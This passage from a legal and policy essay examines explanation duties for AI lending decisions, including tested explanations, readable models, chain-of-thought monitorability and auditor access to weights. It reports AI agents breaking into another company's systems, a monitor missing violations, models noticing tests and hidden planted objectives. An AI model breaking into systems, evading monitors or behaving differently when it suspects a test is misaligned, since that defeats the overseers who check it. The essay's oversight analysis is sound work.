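How much explanation duties need to change depends on their purpose. If they exist only to help the roofer object to being refused, a small change might be enough. A regulator who also wants to learn what the lender's system is optimising for needs evidence that no refusal letter contains, and the main proposals differ over who should have to produce it.

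### Explaining so that people can object

On the most modest view, an explanation is meant to let a person contest a decision, not to expose the system's objective. The AI Act's preamble supports this view, saying that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (DATUREX, *Recital 171*). BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, likewise complains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a decision if they don't know why a company made it. Margot Kaminski argued in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that the GDPR requires enough information for people to use their other rights, including the right to contest. She has since written about Article 86 with Gianclaudio Malgieri in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026).

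An explanation has to be specific if it is to help someone challenge a decision. *Making review rights usable* (Thornhill, 2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information", which gives her nothing to investigate. If the employer tells her that its records show four months of relevant experience and that it required twelve, she can correct the record or argue that more of her experience was relevant, without knowing what the system was optimising for.

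She needs the stated reason to be true, though. The roofer's letter gives his debts as the reason, so he would probably send proof that he can afford the repayments, and the model would reject him again. Some objections are about the system's objective. The profit-seeking lender refused Ben because he would repay early, so he has no wrong figure to correct. BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to include the system's purpose, which would help Ben if the lender stated it candidly.

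A defender of the modest view could reply that people can win a review without knowing the true reason for the decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, distinguishes explanation, which helps people understand a system, from contestation, which lets them challenge its decisions. If an employee reviews the roofer's application from scratch, she may approve it regardless of what counted against it in the model. Thornhill asks for reviewers with the authority to change a decision, and for records, made during the review, of what they considered.

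This would help the roofer, but it would correct only the decisions that people appeal. If the model refused 500 applicants because of their prose and 20 of them asked for a review, the other 480 would still have no loan, and the lender would have learned nothing about the cause.

### The reasons that judges and officials give

The law has long accepted reasons that do not describe the decision-maker's actual thinking. Suppose a judge rules for a tenant on the ground that the landlord's notice was invalid, but was really moved by the landlord's rudeness in court. An appeal court will ask whether the notice was invalid, but will not normally ask what moved her. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also argues that the decision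 was right.

The law can be this tolerant because having to justify a decision restrains the person who makes it. The judge has to slow down, and if she can't find a respectable ground for the ruling she wants, she may change her mind. Her reason also commits her in later cases, because it applies to more than the case she is deciding. If she rules that a notice was invalid because it came a day late, she is committed to treating the next notice that comes a day late as invalid too.

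Courts do reject reasons that are plainly a cover for something else. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. By five votes to four, the court found the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department.

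The same judgment held that asking about citizenship could have been a reasonable choice, so the court objected to the false reason, not the decision. It also accepted that an official may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. Under this lenient standard, a letter that mentioned only the roofer's debts might be acceptable if they had counted against him even slightly.

Such direct evidence of a pretext is rare, so courts often compare similar cases instead. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), prosecutors in Georgia had removed all four remaining black candidates from the jury of a black defendant. They said they had rejected one woman partly because she was divorced and, at 34, too young. But they had accepted three of the four divorced white candidates, and eight white candidates under 36. The Supreme Court concluded from such comparisons, together with the prosecutors' own notes, that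 race had been a substantial motive.

An auditor who submits matched loan applications makes the same kind of comparison with much better evidence. She can change only the prose in the roofer's application, whereas jurors of different races always differ in other ways too.

The law of pretext still fits machines badly in one respect, because it requires that someone knew the real reason and gave another. A lender may sincerely believe the reasons in its letter, so if the law punished only pretexts, the lender would be safest never checking them. A better rule for machines would disregard intent and depend on whether the stated factor made a difference to the decision, as American credit law in effect already does.

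The lender should also have to justify using that factor. Thornhill distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. An accurate letter would tell the roofer that his prose led to the refusal, and the lender would then have to defend refusing loans to people who write awkwardly. The lender couldn't leave that defence to the model, because the model isn't responsible for the lending policy.

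This does hold machines to a higher standard than judges, which one could object to, but nobody can rerun a judge as they can a model. Writing reasons also restrains a judge, whereas a letter written after a model's decision can't have affected that decision.

### Whether explanations do more harm than good

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues base a much broader attack on this difference. They argue that reasons serve four purposes in law: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect both parties as people who act for reasons, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Having to explain a decision doesn't make a machine deliberate more carefully or worry about its reputation. Tools such as SHAP give at best a clue that an expert could follow up. They doubt that a machine can show respect for anyone. They conclude that explanations of automated decisions mainly strengthen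 the decision-maker's authority, by making people accept the decisions.

They consider this dangerous. They cite a study in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request if it came with a justification, even one that contained no information. They also cite a 2017 survey, which found that research on explanations increasingly focused on making users trust or buy things, while work on showing how systems function had levelled off. On this argument, the roofer might be better off with an unexplained refusal than with his letter. He would at least know that he had not received a reason, and he might complain instead of spending two years paying down his debts.

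*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), a legal analysis by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, gives this view some support. It derives requirements for explanation tools from several areas of European law and concludes that current tools do not fully meet them, especially on correctness.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' argument is weakest on how explanation duties affect designers and companies. They say any effect is probably small, but they leave the question open. The effect could be large, because a lender that must give accurate reasons may choose a scorecard over a language model for that purpose alone. The duty would then have improved the lender's decisions before any applicant received an explanation. The argument also predates the widespread use of reasoning models, whose written reasoning comes before the answer and can affect it.

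An explanation did help the Finnish loan applicant win his case, but he also owed his success partly to the ombudsman's powers. This suggests that a duty to explain works when somebody can check the explanation.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no alternative, but they point out that people trust a compass or a bridge without an explanation because they trust the experts who checked it. For loans, the equivalent might be a duty to test outcomes. Suppose that, among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the lender approves 80% of native speakers and 65% of everyone else. A regulator could act on that gap without reading any of the letters, but only if someone had recorded applicants' first language. The test would also not tell the roofer why he was refused the loan for his van.

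### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to avoid the problem by banning unreadable models from many serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If a lender sent out 10,000 letters based on an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, it would misinform about 1,000 people.

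Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful categories. In her best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 100 items of information. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, companies that sell black boxes would have to report how well readable models do on the same task.

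A scorecard for the lender might award points for income, debts and time in the job. It could penalise prose only if someone added a line for it, which anyone reading the card would see. The scorecard would also make the counterfactuals easy to calculate.

People can read a model and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. People who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output, but people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. The Finnish lender's points table was also simple enough to read, but it still discriminated, and its simplicity helped only once an investigator looked at it.

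The other objection is that some information doesn't fit on a scorecard. The roofer's statement explains that a van would let him take bigger jobs, which may be the best evidence that he can repay. The lender could have staff read the statements and record whether each loan would raise the borrower's earnings, but the prose might then influence them. Rudin's rule wouldn't settle this case, because it applies only where a readable model performs as well. The weaker rule would at least require the lender to show how much accuracy the language model adds. If it adds half a percentage point, it's hard to see why applicants should accept a system that nobody can explain.

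### Counting only explanations that someone has tested

If the lender keeps its language model, the law could recognise a letter only after somebody has tested it by changing the cited factor and checking whether the decision changes. Barez and colleagues want causal tests before anyone relies on a model's stated reasoning, and this legal duty would apply the same idea to letters.

In the SHAP example, the model gave the roofer a 50% probability of approval and the average applicant 80%. Suppose the lender approves anyone at 70% or above. If the tester replaces the roofer's debts with average ones, his probability rises to 60%, so he is still refused and the letter fails the test. If the tester instead replaces his statement with an average one, his probability rises to 74%, so a letter that gave the statement as the reason would pass.

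The tester can reject the first letter using only the factor the lender named, even if she does not suspect the prose. If the law also required the lender to replace each part of the form in turn, each refusal like this one could be traced to the statement with four extra runs. One more run, with the same facts about the van in better English, would show whether the statement's content or its writing was responsible.

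The regulator should set how far the test changes each factor, for example to the level of a typical approved applicant. If the lender could choose, it might test the roofer with no debts at all, find that he reaches 71%, and pass the letter that blames his debts. The tester should also change all the cited facts together. The baker in the earlier example had two obstacles, either of which was enough to refuse her, so a complete and true letter would fail if the tester changed only one at a time.

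A letter explaining a lending decision should be tested by changing the facts and rerunning the decision, because the applicant wants to know what counted against him and what would have changed the result. That test might be wrong for judging a 30-page chain of thought. A lender might object that researchers can't agree on how to test faithfulness, so the law would be picking a side in an unfinished debate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports one such disagreement from the work of Zaman and Srivastava. For some models, other tests accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed the test of whether they mentioned a hint. But those tests measure different things, and the law can choose among them by what an applicant needs to know.

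Passing the test would show that the statement mattered, but a regulator would learn little about the system's objective from it, as from any true account of a single decision.

### Keeping models monitorable

An explanation duty on the lender does not stop the developer from building models whose work is harder to follow. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. They start from the incidents of 2026, especially the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

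Accountability often depends on what someone knew or intended. A driver who hits a pedestrian on purpose has committed a different offence from one who didn't see him. To draw similar distinctions for AI agents, courts or regulators would need some evidence of what led to an action. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which covers systems designed to refuse illegal orders and methods, includes a part on how to evaluate an AI system's mental states.

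Korbak and colleagues recommend only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A statute could go further by making developers measure monitorability before each release, forbidding them to reward reasoning for looking acceptable, and requiring them to justify designs that let a model do more work without writing it down. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect this kind of monitoring to matter more as companies use AI where the stakes are higher.

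More readable reasoning doesn't always help the monitor, however. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK's AISI, in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. The reasoning may have made violations seem less suspicious. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

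This is an argument against relying on one kind of evidence, not against monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. A duty based on this definition would let developers replace today's chains of thought if they found something better. Complying would still cost money, and a developer that bore the cost alone would be at a disadvantage, which is a reason to impose the duty on all developers by law.

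The roofer would gain little directly from this duty, because assessing a short loan form takes little written reasoning. That reasoning might still help an investigator who compared many loan files, if the system had not been trained to make it look respectable. The duty makes most sense for agents that carry out long tasks.

### Giving auditors the weights and the training data

Auditors with access to a model's weights and training data have found planted objectives that an auditor limited to conversation missed. This is the main argument for giving independent auditors a legal right to that access. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for safety thresholds that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies can enforce, according to TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information from*.

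Voluntary access tends to have gaps. After the Hugging Face break-in, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had about 1,300 agent transcripts but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. This meant they could not rerun a decision with one detail changed. According to Exame, OpenAI for a time asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

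Developers object that weights are extremely valuable and that every extra copy could be stolen. This is a good reason to have auditors work on the developer's premises, but a poor reason to deny them access. The European court has already accepted that a company can show trade secrets to an authority without showing them to the applicant.

A more serious objection is that an audit can reassure people even when it misses a problem. Auditing methods miss many hidden objectives, so a certificate on the lender's website might increase trust without giving people more reason for it, which is what Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear explanations will do. Auditors should therefore have to publish how often their methods find deliberately planted problems. A lender that picks and pays its own auditor also has an incentive to pick a lenient one, which a regulator could prevent by appointing the auditor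 itself.

Auditors should use real applications where they can. In an OpenAI study of six models, reported by Exame, the models' output expressed suspicion of a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real programming work examined. Applications from the lender's archive, with one detail changed, should look less like a test than invented ones.

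### When the lender must explain and the developer has the model

Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, an article for the law blog MediaLaws, Simona Demkova calls this the weakest link in the chain. Her example is an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's screening system for visa-free visitors. She thinks he could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying he searched the system and checked the result by hand. He can't tell whether the result came from discriminatory profiling, because only the system's provider knows enough to find out.

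She proposes reading the article together with public authorities' duty to give reasons and base decisions on complete information. The officer would then have to consult the provider before explaining the refusal. This is sensible for public bodies, but a private lender has no such constitutional duty. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) also finds Article 86 weak on enforceability and accountability.

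For the lender, it would help to know which company's choices caused the problem. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, to trace responsibility through the choices people made, from what the system should optimise for, through its training, deployment and the user's instructions, to the care taken afterwards. The lender chose the twelve-month reward and wrote the prompt, while the developer chose how to train the model that the lender started from.

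The preference for fluent writers could have come from the developer or the lender, since some models favour formal applications without any training on loans. An auditor could test this by submitting the same matched applications to the developer's original model, with the lender's prompt. If better prose raises approvals by 3 percentage points in the original model and by 24 in the lender's version, most of the preference came from the lender's training. If the two gaps are equal, the developer has the relevant evidence, and a duty that applies only to the lender will not produce it.

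All of this depends on the evidence being kept. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months (ComplexDiscovery). The 2026 Omnibus postponed these rules too. In the United States, credit rules require lenders to keep a consumer's application for 25 months. Neither the logs nor the application is enough to repeat a decision if the developer has replaced the model. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, identifies a similar gap in American state laws, which require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

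A workable duty would therefore make the developer preserve each version of a model that lenders use, together with its settings, for as long as applicants can bring a claim. The developer could run the tests on its own computers and send back only the results, without handing over the weights. If the developer refused, the lender should not be able to use that as an excuse, because a lender that cannot find out why its system rejects people can switch to another supplier, whereas the roofer has no say in which model the lender uses.

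### What each proposal would find at the lender

The lender's system has a hidden factor, the roofer's prose, and may have a hidden objective of selecting fluent writers whether or not they repay. The proposals differ considerably in which of the two they would expose.

| Proposal | Would it expose the influence of prose? | Would it expose the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for contesting decisions | Only if the letter happens to be true | No |
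| Outcome tests in place of explanations | Perhaps, if someone compares applicants by first language | No |
| Readable models only | Yes, because the scorecard would list it | It would show the whole rule, but not why the lender chose it |
| Tested explanations | Yes, if the test covers every part of the form | Not from single decisions |
| Monitorable models | Perhaps, across many files | Rarely for short loan decisions, more often for agents on long tasks |
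| Auditors with full access | Very likely | Possibly, and with better odds than the others |

Requiring every measure for every system would be wasteful, but the cheap tests could show when the expensive ones are worth ordering. Suppose a regulator draws 200 refusal letters at random and reruns each application with all the cited facts improved to the level of a typical approved applicant. If 10 applicants are still refused, they may simply have more obstacles than fit in a letter. If 120 are still refused, something the lender has not named is deciding most of its refusals, and the regulator has learned this without having to guess that the unnamed factor is prose.

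She could then order the lender to vary the other parts of each application and hand over its old loan records. These would probably show her that the model favours fluent writers. To find out whether it favours fluency for its own sake, she would need to test it on fluent applicants with poor repayment records and less fluent applicants with good ones, and perhaps get the developer's help in examining the model's weights. Under a law written this way, the roofer would still get a letter, but the lender would have to test the explanation before sending it. If enough letters failed, the regulator would have grounds to inspect the model's internals.
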